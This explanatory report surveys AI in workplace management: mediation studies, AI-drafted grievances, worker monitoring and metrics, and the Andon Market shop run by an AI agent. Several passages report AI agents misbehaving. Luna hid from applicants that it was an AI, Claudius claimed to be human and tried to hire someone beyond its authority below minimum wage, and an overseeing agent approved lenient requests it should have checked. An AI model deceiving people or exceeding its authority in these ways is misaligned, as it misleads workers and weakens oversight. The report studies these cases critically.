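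When the system relayed the juniors' views, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they thought they came from a machine, so the juniors watched the group dismiss their own opinions. When the system posted only its own arguments, juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. Neither version changed the outcome much, and 80% of decisions across all the groups went the seniors' way. With only 24 groups, the study could have missed a modest effect on decisions.

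*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) similarly found that group members were less willing to adopt a contribution if they thought it came from an AI, although the effect weakened when AI agents made up more of the group. An anonymous channel therefore protects a junior employee but reduces their influence somewhat. It may be better for the system to help the employee prepare the argument, and for the chair to ask for it and listen.

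People must also be willing to tell the system what they think. A human mediator can promise to keep a confidence, but a company that owns the system can usually read its logs, and it also sets the pay of the people who write to it. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) models an AI system that tells two workers something about their project before they write to each other. The firm and the workers both gain if this only adds context and leaves what the workers tell each other unchanged. In other conditions, the messages that are best for the firm leave the workers worse off on average than if they had talked without the system.

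Evidence from real workplaces is thin. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes a randomised trial with about 2,000 consultants at a global firm but has no results yet. The trial would compare a weekly conversation with an AI agent, surveys plus a human coach, and no formal channel. Tamme and Levin suspect that the agent will collect more usable suggestions but that people will feel less heard. Until there are results, a company that wants candid answers should have an outside supplier run the system, delete the private messages afterwards and show managers only the statement everyone has approved.

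### Disputes between colleagues

The need for workplace mediation is large. Pinsent Masons' *UK employers turn to mediation as Acas urges action on workplace conflict* reports that 44% of UK workers had experienced some dispute or disagreement. It also cites research by Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, in which a third of workplaces lacked the skills to mediate effectively. Most of these disputes won't justify the cost of a professional mediator. A language model costs little, is available the same evening and can go over a grievance as many times as someone needs. It also has no personal relationships in the office. Participants in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, expected AI mediation to be cheap, fast, neutral and less upsetting than going to court.

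Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested some of these hopes on 164 people, who each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. The two sides had posted hostile reviews of each other. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale after the AI mediator wrote, but did not fall significantly in the other two conditions. The AI mediator proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. A typical proposal was that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and both sides update their reviews.

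Sellers and buyers failed to settle in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, and these differences could be due to chance. Another AI system played the buyer in every dispute, and a model rated the emotions, agreeing only moderately with human raters about anger and compassion. The mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue. This information helps a great deal in finding trade-offs, but few real disputants would reveal it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can suggest a deal than that angry people will accept it.

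A more modest use is to prepare people before they meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people prepared with an AI system and 18 with a human mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The groups were small and the results are short-term impressions, but the risk is low because a person still runs the meeting. Kim and Fong (2026) write in *Managing Conflict* that managers also use AI to prepare for difficult conversations, by rehearsing mediation and drafting feedback.

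Respondents in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be worse, especially if they were sceptical about AI in general. Attitudes may improve with experience, since few respondents are likely to have tried such a discussion, and the Habermas Machine's participants endorsed its statements knowing that an algorithm had written them. But employees may not feel free to refuse an AI mediator, so companies should always offer a human one as well.

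Many workplace disputes are about facts. Ana says that Ben approved a change to a supplier's contract by phone, and Ben says he did not. A system that looks for wording both will sign might propose that "the approval process was unclear". That would excuse whichever of them is wrong and blame whoever designed the process. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. A model can help by listing the points Ana and Ben agree on and searching that week's emails, but if the call left no record, someone has to question them both. A complaint of bullying needs an investigation first, because a position halfway between the two accounts could be unjust to either person.

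A named manager should also adopt or reject the draft, attach the remaining objections and give reasons. Five people can accept a statement without any of them committing to carry it out, and if the half-finished billing move goes wrong, saying that the group agreed does not identify who is responsible.

### Complaints written with AI

Employees already use models in disputes with their employers. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims to Britain's employment tribunals rose 39% in one year. The backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000. The tribunals' presidents, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, thought AI was probably making claims more complex and inflating estimates of loss. One lawyer described submissions of hundreds of pages that included every possible claim, strong or weak.

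Another lawyer, Danielle Parsons, replied that the delays predate the technology and that AI helps workers who cannot afford advice. Both lawyers could be right. Employees who would once have given up for lack of a lawyer now add to the total whether their case is sound or hopeless, so the number of claims alone doesn't show how many have merit.

Employers notice AI-assisted complaints before a case reaches a tribunal. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of European business leaders have seen more complaints, grievances or legal claims prepared with AI. In a poll of 200 personnel managers for Irwin Mitchell, reported in *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025), 60% suspected AI use in at least one grievance. Suspicion is weak evidence of AI use, and Irwin Mitchell is a law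 firm that advises on such disputes.

Employers have their own tools for handling disputes. HR Acuity, which sells such software, reports that 70% of the teams it surveyed were trying out AI or using it in limited ways in 2025. *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that assesses a dispute and suggests to personnel departments and managers how to respond. A tool like this advises one side, so a company that presented it to staff as a neutral mediator would mislead them.

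When both sides use a language model, a grievance can turn into an exchange of long letters that neither person has fully read. Gordon (2026), a lawyer writing for the International Bar Association, observes in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* that employees' submissions used to be short and factual and are now often long, legalistic and light on detail. A manager who gets one should avoid having a model answer it in the same style. Half an hour spent asking the employee what happened, when, who saw it and what would put it right will usually produce more of the missing facts than another letter.

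## Putting an AI agent in charge of staff

In most of the cases so far, a human manager delegated one task and kept the rest. At Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has hired the staff, set their shifts, dealt with their lateness and recommended dismissing one of them. The shop is the best-documented case of an agent managing people, though it has only a handful of employees.

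Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, makes its money by testing AI models on real-world tasks. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing the company. Andon Labs gains from publicity, but it has also published many of Luna's mistakes.

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the premises, gave Luna a company card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, and asked it to set up a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, and writes to staff on Slack. Andon Labs obtained the permits, and its staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

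Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, as Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* notes. The Next Web's account of the summer dismissal names the same model, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed models in between.

### Hiring and disclosure

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no experience in shops, a reason many human managers would give. In Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, one successful applicant, Felix Johnson, says that Luna offered him $21 an hour and that he negotiated it up to $24.

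Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But if a fact about a job would deter good applicants, they have an interest in knowing it before they accept. Advertisements rarely name the manager, but most people meet their future boss before they start. At Andon Market, a short phone call could be the only contact. A company that lets an agent hire should state in the advertisement, and again at the start of the call, that an AI will be the boss.

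### Shifts and authority

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. It also arbitrarily decided not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then reversed the decision after talking to the team. Luna sometimes cancelled shifts unexpectedly, and people at Andon Labs had to work out how to pay the affected workers. A scheduling error can reduce an hourly worker's pay unless a person steps in.

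Luna also gave its staff too little authority. Customers order by talking to Luna on a blue telephone. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was not authorised to take cash, a card or an online payment. After about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, the visitors received two broken mugs. Most shops let staff make sales when the manager is unreachable.

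### The dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. With only six on-time arrivals, the employee must have been late for the third time by the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and the late arrivals were unexcused, the handbook required a formal warning by then.

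Luna logged only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals. Andon Labs says this happened because the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. An agent can work only with the text it is currently processing and has to search its saved notes for anything older, which Luna did not do. The employee also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

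Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna agreed to dismissal after a member of Andon Labs' staff told it about earlier warnings. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna thought the news was best delivered in a conversation, and so by a person.

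Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. On the four levels of delegation, though, Luna only recommended the firing. Asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" hints at the answer, so the episode is better evidence that an agent will follow a human's lead than that it will dismiss people unprompted. Andon Labs admits it had to remind Luna to act. When it replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same hints, the agreement between models partly reflects Andon Labs's own view.

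An ordinary timekeeping program could have prevented the first failure by counting late arrivals and sending an alert at the third, as it would for a human manager who had forgotten the rules. A language model is more useful for the next step, which is to ask the employee what is going on and make sense of the answer. The second failure came from unrecorded knowledge. Andon Labs' staff had spoken to the employee in person, and Luna changed its advice as soon as it learned of the conversation.

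Accounts differ on how much warning the employee had. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes escalating warnings and additional training over several months. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary on TIME magazine's report, counts 27 occasions on which Luna told late staff "no worries". Both may be true, but an employee who keeps hearing that lateness doesn't matter has not been clearly warned that it could get them fired. Human managers make the same mistake, and the remedy is for the agent to log every late arrival and send the same message each time.

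Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. He also warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Luna's leniency therefore protects its staff poorly, because the next model may be less lenient. They are better protected by having Andon Labs as their legal employer, which gives them guaranteed pay and full legal rights. When the shop opened, the company wrote that no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, and added "for now", as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). An ordinary employer that copied the agent without this human backing would be running a riskier experiment.

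### The shop's losses

The shop had lost about $13,000 when Accounting Today visited in April. LobsterBlog says it started with $100,000 and had $61,186 five months later, an average fall of nearly $7,800 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) suggests that it was still short of customers in September. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires was more worried by this than by the dismissal.

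New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. There was also no human-run shop with the same budget and location for comparison. But some of the errors were clearly Luna's, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then putting the other 999 on sale.

### What better models and tools fixed

Andon Labs had already tried a simpler version with Anthropic. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

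Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and got a customer database, a web browser, a way to set itself reminders, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but it says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but Claudius's promises became realistic. Luna also had a procedure for lateness, but nothing required Luna to follow it.

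Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and tended to miss the same problems. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, worked out better, probably because its job was clearly separate. A company that wants one agent to check another's treatment of staff should therefore use at least a different model, and preferably a person.

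The newer models were still gullible. When one employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new boss, and Claudius announced that a man called Mihir was now chief executive. Staff could use the same trick on an agent that approves holidays or overtime, for example by claiming that everybody had already agreed to a swap.

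Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This fits Luna's attitude to lateness, although the lost handbook also partly explains it.

### The Stockholm café

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

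The café depended on its baristas to correct their AI boss when it made mistakes that anyone in the kitchen could see. Correcting an agent is easier when its mistakes are funny and the staff have secure jobs. Someone who feared losing their next shift might follow a mistaken instruction instead.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a successful first two weeks. But according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini had lost $6,000 running the café by the time Andon Labs replaced it with one of OpenAI's GPT models. Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, which is some evidence that an agent can meet basic legal standards, at least when a human company is the employer.

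Trying different models as manager of a real café can't show which one manages best, because the season, the customers and the staff change along with the model. Andon Labs now copies the state of a real business into a simulation and lets several models continue from the same point. This makes the comparison fair, but the simulated staff may not behave like real staff.

At a Fortune conference in June, Lichtenberg reports, Petersson told the audience that agents do better in simpler businesses. Before the conference, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another of the company's agents all at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Newer models probably handle this better, but a manager of 25 people gets requests like this every day, and wrongly recording that someone's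 leave or pay is settled does more harm than a late delivery.

### Trust in an AI boss

An AI agent might have trouble with its staff even if it managed perfectly. Li and Bitterly, management researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that workers trusted an AI boss much less than a human one who made the same decisions. They interviewed 20 food delivery workers in Shenzhen and surveyed 400 more there and in Linyi. An algorithm alone managed half of these workers, assigning orders, imposing fines and ending contracts. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped them contest penalties.

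That survey can't isolate the effect of having an AI boss, because the drivers with human managers also got better treatment. Li and Bitterly isolated this effect in a separate experiment, which asked 400 employees in the United States to imagine delivering for a platform with the same pay and monitoring. Half read that their manager was an AI system, and half read that it was a regional manager.

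Li and Bitterly explain the gap with a standard account in which trust rests on ability, integrity and benevolence. People accept that software can be competent and consistent, but they do not believe it cares about them. In further studies with more than 1,500 American employees, the gap was large when people wanted emotional support, as in a crisis, and small for routine matters such as a request for time off. The drivers also trusted the mixed system more when they could see the human managers at work, for instance when one publicly overruled a wrong penalty. A person who silently reviews an agent's decisions, as happened with the dismissal at Andon Market, may therefore improve the decisions without increasing trust much.

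A language model managing staff can lose the rota or fail to disclose that it is an AI, and staff who find out will have reason to trust its ability and integrity less. Li and Bitterly credit AI with an "undeniable advantage" in both, but that may hold only for algorithms with fixed rules.

In an experiment by Cui and Yasseri (2026), participants experienced a manager's decision instead of imagining one. Cui and Yasseri randomly assigned teams of three a human or AI manager, presented as male, female or of no stated gender. Each team worked under its manager, who then chose the best performer for an extra award. At first, participants had no strong preference. After the award, winners rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, while the others lowered their ratings. Winners rated male managers more highly, whether human or AI. The others judged female managers more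 harshly, and female AI managers most harshly.

Two of every three participants missed out, so an AI manager that hands out scarce rewards is likely to have more critics than admirers, as a human manager would. The finding also matters for the design of agents. Luna and Mona both have women's names, and Andon Labs calls each of them "she". A company can avoid this prejudice by giving its agent no gender, although staff may assume one anyway.

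### Prompting people to plan their day

Benevolence should matter least in routine tasks such as reminding people to plan their work. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* reports on a trial at Student Marketing Agency, a Canadian firm whose student employees work flexible hours from home. Inspira, which sells the AI manager being tested, ran the trial with academics from Columbia University, Arizona State University and the University of Wisconsin. They divided 26 employees into three groups.

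| Who prompted the staff | Planned their workday in advance | Logged in on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | 44% | 42% |
| Human manager | 45% | 44% |
| Both together | 72% | 46% |

The AI did about as well as the human. The two together did much better at getting people to plan, but hardly better at getting them to log in on time. Each group had around nine people, so one person who switched from never planning to always planning would move the group's planning rate by about 11 points. Two or three unusually organised people could account for the whole gap between 45% and 72%. The combined group may also have had more reminders, in which case a second human manager might have worked equally well.

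The figures also differ between accounts. HR Daily Advisor describes what seems to be the same trial or a closely related one, with 27 employees of a digital marketing firm. It reports a clear win for the AI, which got people to plan 74.32% of the time, compared with 60.41% for the human, whereas the other account reports a tie. Both sets of results come from a company with a product to sell, so they justify a larger trial but not a purchase.

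Hannu Rauma, the senior manager at the agency, thought that relations with his staff had improved. He said they used to feel like those between a father and a child, and that he had more light-hearted conversations once the software took over chasing staff. His employees might describe the change differently.

### Imagined and experienced bosses

Surveys generally find strong resistance to AI bosses. *The Data is In* (Whatcott, 2025) reports a survey by Workday, which sells personnel software. It found that 75% of employees were comfortable working alongside AI agents, 45% with an AI that assigned their tasks and only 30% with an AI that managed them. As Whatcott notes, the survey never defined "managed", so some people may have pictured an AI that could sack them and others one that sorted their inbox.

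The people who work for Luna are much more relaxed. Johnson considers it a decent boss and got its approval to display local artists' paintings in the shop. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". Both chose to work in an unusual shop, still had their jobs when reporters asked, and had an undemanding boss and a human employer who guaranteed their pay. Survey respondents have no reason to imagine these conditions.

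Familiarity matters too, but it doesn't always make people more comfortable. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick Claudius and then lost interest, and an AI shopkeeper in the office came to seem surprisingly normal. But the drivers in Li and Bitterly's survey already worked under an algorithm, one that could fine them or suspend their accounts. In Cui and Yasseri's experiment, opinions improved or worsened depending on who got the award.

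People who have an AI boss mostly judge it by how it treats them, rather than by the idea of having one, as survey respondents do. A company that pilots an agent should therefore ask its staff about it several times, including after the agent has refused someone's holiday request, and also ask people who leave.

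## Monitoring and rating workers by metrics

Few companies have an agent like Luna, but many use software to measure their workers. Warehouses count parcels, call centres time calls and offices log when people sign in. These figures can lead to a bonus, a warning or a dismissal before any manager has judged the work. Language models extend this measurement to work that consists mostly of talk and text, and can also write the justification for a rating.

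### From counting to reading

Older monitoring software could record how long a call lasted and whether the customer rang back, but a supervisor had to listen to find out whether the operator was patient. A language model can score the transcript of every call for courtesy or accuracy, and do the same with emails, chat messages and reports. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), AI now combines survey comments, chats and behaviour in one view of an employee. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that language models could bring colleagues' feedback and the quality of someone's communication into ratings, which earlier software handled poorly.

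Scoring all of a worker's output instead of a sample reduces the effect of chance on the rating. In a hypothetical call centre, a supervisor listens to five of an operator's 800 calls each month. If scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average based on five calls is typically off by about 7 points (15/√5). A model that scores all 800 reduces that to about half a point. But scoring more calls doesn't reduce a consistent error. If the software mishears a regional accent and the model deducts 3 points from each call, the average is still 3 points too low after 800 calls, and the low score looks more convincing because chance can no longer explain it.

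*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou et al., 2026) used a model to sort queries that staff had sent to a company's AI assistant into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and off-task. On 1,000 queries, the model's agreement with the majority of three human raters was 0.815, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but the question was easy, and human judges would disagree more about whether an operator had handled a grieving customer well. The employees also had no reason to tailor their queries to the classifier, since it did not affect their pay.

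### How common the tools are

The broadest figures on adoption come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), which surveyed over 6,000 middle managers in six countries for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Managers reported whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The last row of the table is from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

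| Share of firms with tools that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of these things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitor conversations and messages | 55% | 6% | 8% |

The 90% figure for American firms counts programs that allocate shifts, with or without AI, so it does not mean that software judges workers in all of those firms. Firms were more likely to use software to reward good performance (23% across all countries) than to punish poor performance (14%). The last row is the most relevant to language models, because they can now score conversations at scale. American firms were already far ahead on that measure.

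Workers report less of this than managers do. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) analyses a telephone survey of 27,242 European workers from spring 2022. About 53% said their organisation used digital devices to monitor them, allocate their work automatically or have others rate their performance. The questions and years differ from the OECD's, and some workers may not know what their employer's software does.

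In the OECD's survey, nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern. Some 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' health. Because the survey asked managers, it can't show how many workers were harmed.

### What monitoring can improve

A manager who rates people from memory tends to give too much weight to recent events and to favour people who sit nearby. Software applies the same rule to everyone, including people the manager dislikes. Weekly figures may also show by the second week that a new employee is stuck, when a colleague could still sort it out in an afternoon. With only an annual review, the problem might not come up until December.

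In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions. American managers commonly believed the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The managers were judging their own decisions, so their answers are weak evidence that the decisions were better.

In the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye* (2014), employees who were assessed more often handled calls better. Reviews of many studies are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that monitoring improved performance overall, and found that it increased stress. In Human Resources Director's *Is employee monitoring effective?*, Melissa Wheeler of RMIT University describes a review of 57 studies. Performance rose in some and fell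 in others, perhaps because people were retaliating. The effect probably depends heavily on whether the employer uses the figures to help people or only to catch them out.

Equal treatment also depends on how managers handle errors in the record. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in the United States. When a worker stops scanning items for more than a few minutes, the system logs "time off task", and the worker must explain the gap to a manager, who can accept the explanation or issue a warning. One worker whose hour of work was logged as a break felt lucky to be on good terms with management. Another said that managers edited records to make their own figures look better. In such a workplace, favouritism has moved from rating people to correcting their records, where it is harder to see. A company can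 reduce it by logging every correction and checking whose requests managers refuse.

### Why narrow metrics distort work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the main danger of metrics in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the worker finds a measured and an unmeasured task equally tiring, adding even a small bonus to the salary for each unit of the measured task draws all of the effort to it. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to avoid either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. A fixed salary can therefore be best even when the employer can measure one task perfectly and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

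At a hypothetical support desk, a worker can spend an hour clearing a ticket, which is worth 1 to the company, or helping colleagues, which is worth 1.5. The colleagues need about three hours of help a day.

| In an eight-hour day | Fixed salary | Paid per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on tickets | 5 | 8 |
| Hours helping colleagues | 3 | 0 |
| The metric (tickets cleared) | 5 | 8 |
| Total value | 5 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 9.5 | 8 × 1 = 8 |

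The metric rises 60% while total value falls about 16%. A manager who sees only the metric will think the bonus worked.

The usual argument for bonuses is that they also make people work faster. In this example, the worker would have to clear tickets about 19% faster for the company to break even (8 × 1.19 ≈ 9.5). If colleagues needed only one hour of help a day, the total value under a salary would be 8.5, and working about 6% faster would be enough. Narrow metrics therefore do the least damage in jobs with little unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom also proposed dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest on a salary.

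Cheon and Erickson found similar distortions at Amazon, where a system tracks workers who stow, pick or pack. The expected picking rate rises from about 200 items an hour for new workers to 420 in peak season. The system can't track teaching, so one worker who trains others has to enter a code by hand, or the time looks idle.

Workers also raised their rates with tricks. Some pickers printed barcodes and scanned them in one spot instead of walking to each shelf. A worker with ten copies of a book scanned one of them ten times and then shelved the whole pile at once. Others logged out for five minutes, hoping the system would give their awkward route to someone else. Scanning one book ten times may be a sensible shortcut, but logging out only passes the slow route to a colleague, which raises one worker's rate by lowering another's. Cheon and Erickson recruited from online communities where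 workers swap complaints and advice, so their interviews are good evidence of how people get around a metric but not of how many do.

A language model could in principle narrow the gap between what a company measures and what it values by reading the chat threads in which employees help each other. It would still miss help given in person. Once staff learned that written help counted, they would also have a reason to give long answers in public channels, even when a quick word would be more useful.

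### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

Several companies have recently measured their staff's use of AI. They typically count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because these are easier to measure than the value of the work. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked about 85,000 colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user's share could have cost over $1.4 million. Some people left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The ranking was unofficial, but people had reason to take it seriously because Meta had told staff to expect reviews to consider "AI-driven impact" and had introduced bonuses of 200% and more for top performers. Meta says that the employee chose to take the leaderboard down, while LeadDev reports that the company closed it.

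Amazon had a similar ranking, KiroRank. Amazon told employees that the figures would not affect their reviews, but several suspected that managers looked anyway, according to Fortune. After staff used AI for useless tasks, Amazon dropped the ranking, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked people not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Ankit Jain, a software founder whom LeadDev quotes, thinks the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management". A token count can show who has not yet tried a tool, but it doesn't measure how well people use it.

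Rankings can also discourage people from helping each other, as in the support desk example. DORA, a research programme on software teams, has heard of developers keeping their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead.

These are press accounts and anecdotes, but Gong and colleagues measured the same behaviour at a large Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month. From April it required 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and then a fine of about 2% of monthly pay. Another 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time in April.

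The quota also led employees to send many unnecessary queries. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries surged before each deadline, and 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July the head office lowered the quota to 100, but some branches took the memo announcing it as optional. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and fifteen still required 200 queries in December. This let the researchers compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota cut the average employee's queries by 29 a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff.

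The sales result is harder to explain than the rest. Writing about 26 pointless queries can hardly take more than an hour or two a month, so the time saved probably doesn't explain a 7% rise. Better use of the assistant or less resentment may have helped. Branches also chose when to switch, which could have affected the result, although sales in the different groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it can't show the effect of having none. The quota did get many people to try the assistant, so a company might reasonably set a modest one for a few months and then drop it.

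Such a figure matters more when it counts towards dismissal. 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that 26 Meta employees sued over lay-offs in May that cut nearly 8,000 jobs. They allege that Meta considered AI use in choosing whom to dismiss, and that their scores were lower because it counted time on sick and maternity leave. An employer can avoid the alleged fault by excluding periods of absence.

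The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on their use of AI but gives no credit for time saved, a figure that staff could easily exaggerate (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). Judging what people produce with AI is better still, but counting their output can also mislead, because the amount of code programmers produce can grow much faster than the amount of software they release.

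### Stress, autonomy and injuries

A metric can harm workers even when it measures their work accurately. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 39 studies from 2022 to 2024. The studies linked algorithmic management to heavier workloads, time pressure, less freedom to decide how to work and less contact with colleagues. Evidence of benefits to workers was limited and largely theoretical.

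The size of the harm is less certain. Müller and colleagues compared European workers by how many of the three functions in the 2022 survey their employers used. Each extra function was associated with 6 to 11% higher odds of a health problem such as fatigue, headaches, or stress, depression or anxiety. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of workers affected rises by a smaller percentage. If 36% of workers have headaches or eyestrain, 11% higher odds raise that to about 38%. Of the three functions, only monitoring was associated with every health problem in the study. The link with accidents was clear only in Greece and Sweden.

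These estimates hold time pressure and lack of autonomy constant. If the software causes both, as the review suggests, the estimates leave out part of the harm. But they could overstate the harm if employers tend to install monitoring in jobs that are unhealthy for reasons the survey didn't cover.

The associations are much stronger in logistics, where software directs the work more closely. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) covers 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers. Those with the most algorithmic management were 2.12 times as likely to report severe distress as those with little or none, 1.92 times as likely to have had an accident that led to sick leave, and 1.54 times as likely to have frequent pain. Only 84 people were in the most exposed group, and the researchers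 recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which may have attracted people with a grievance. Like Müller and colleagues, they surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the software came before the ill health.

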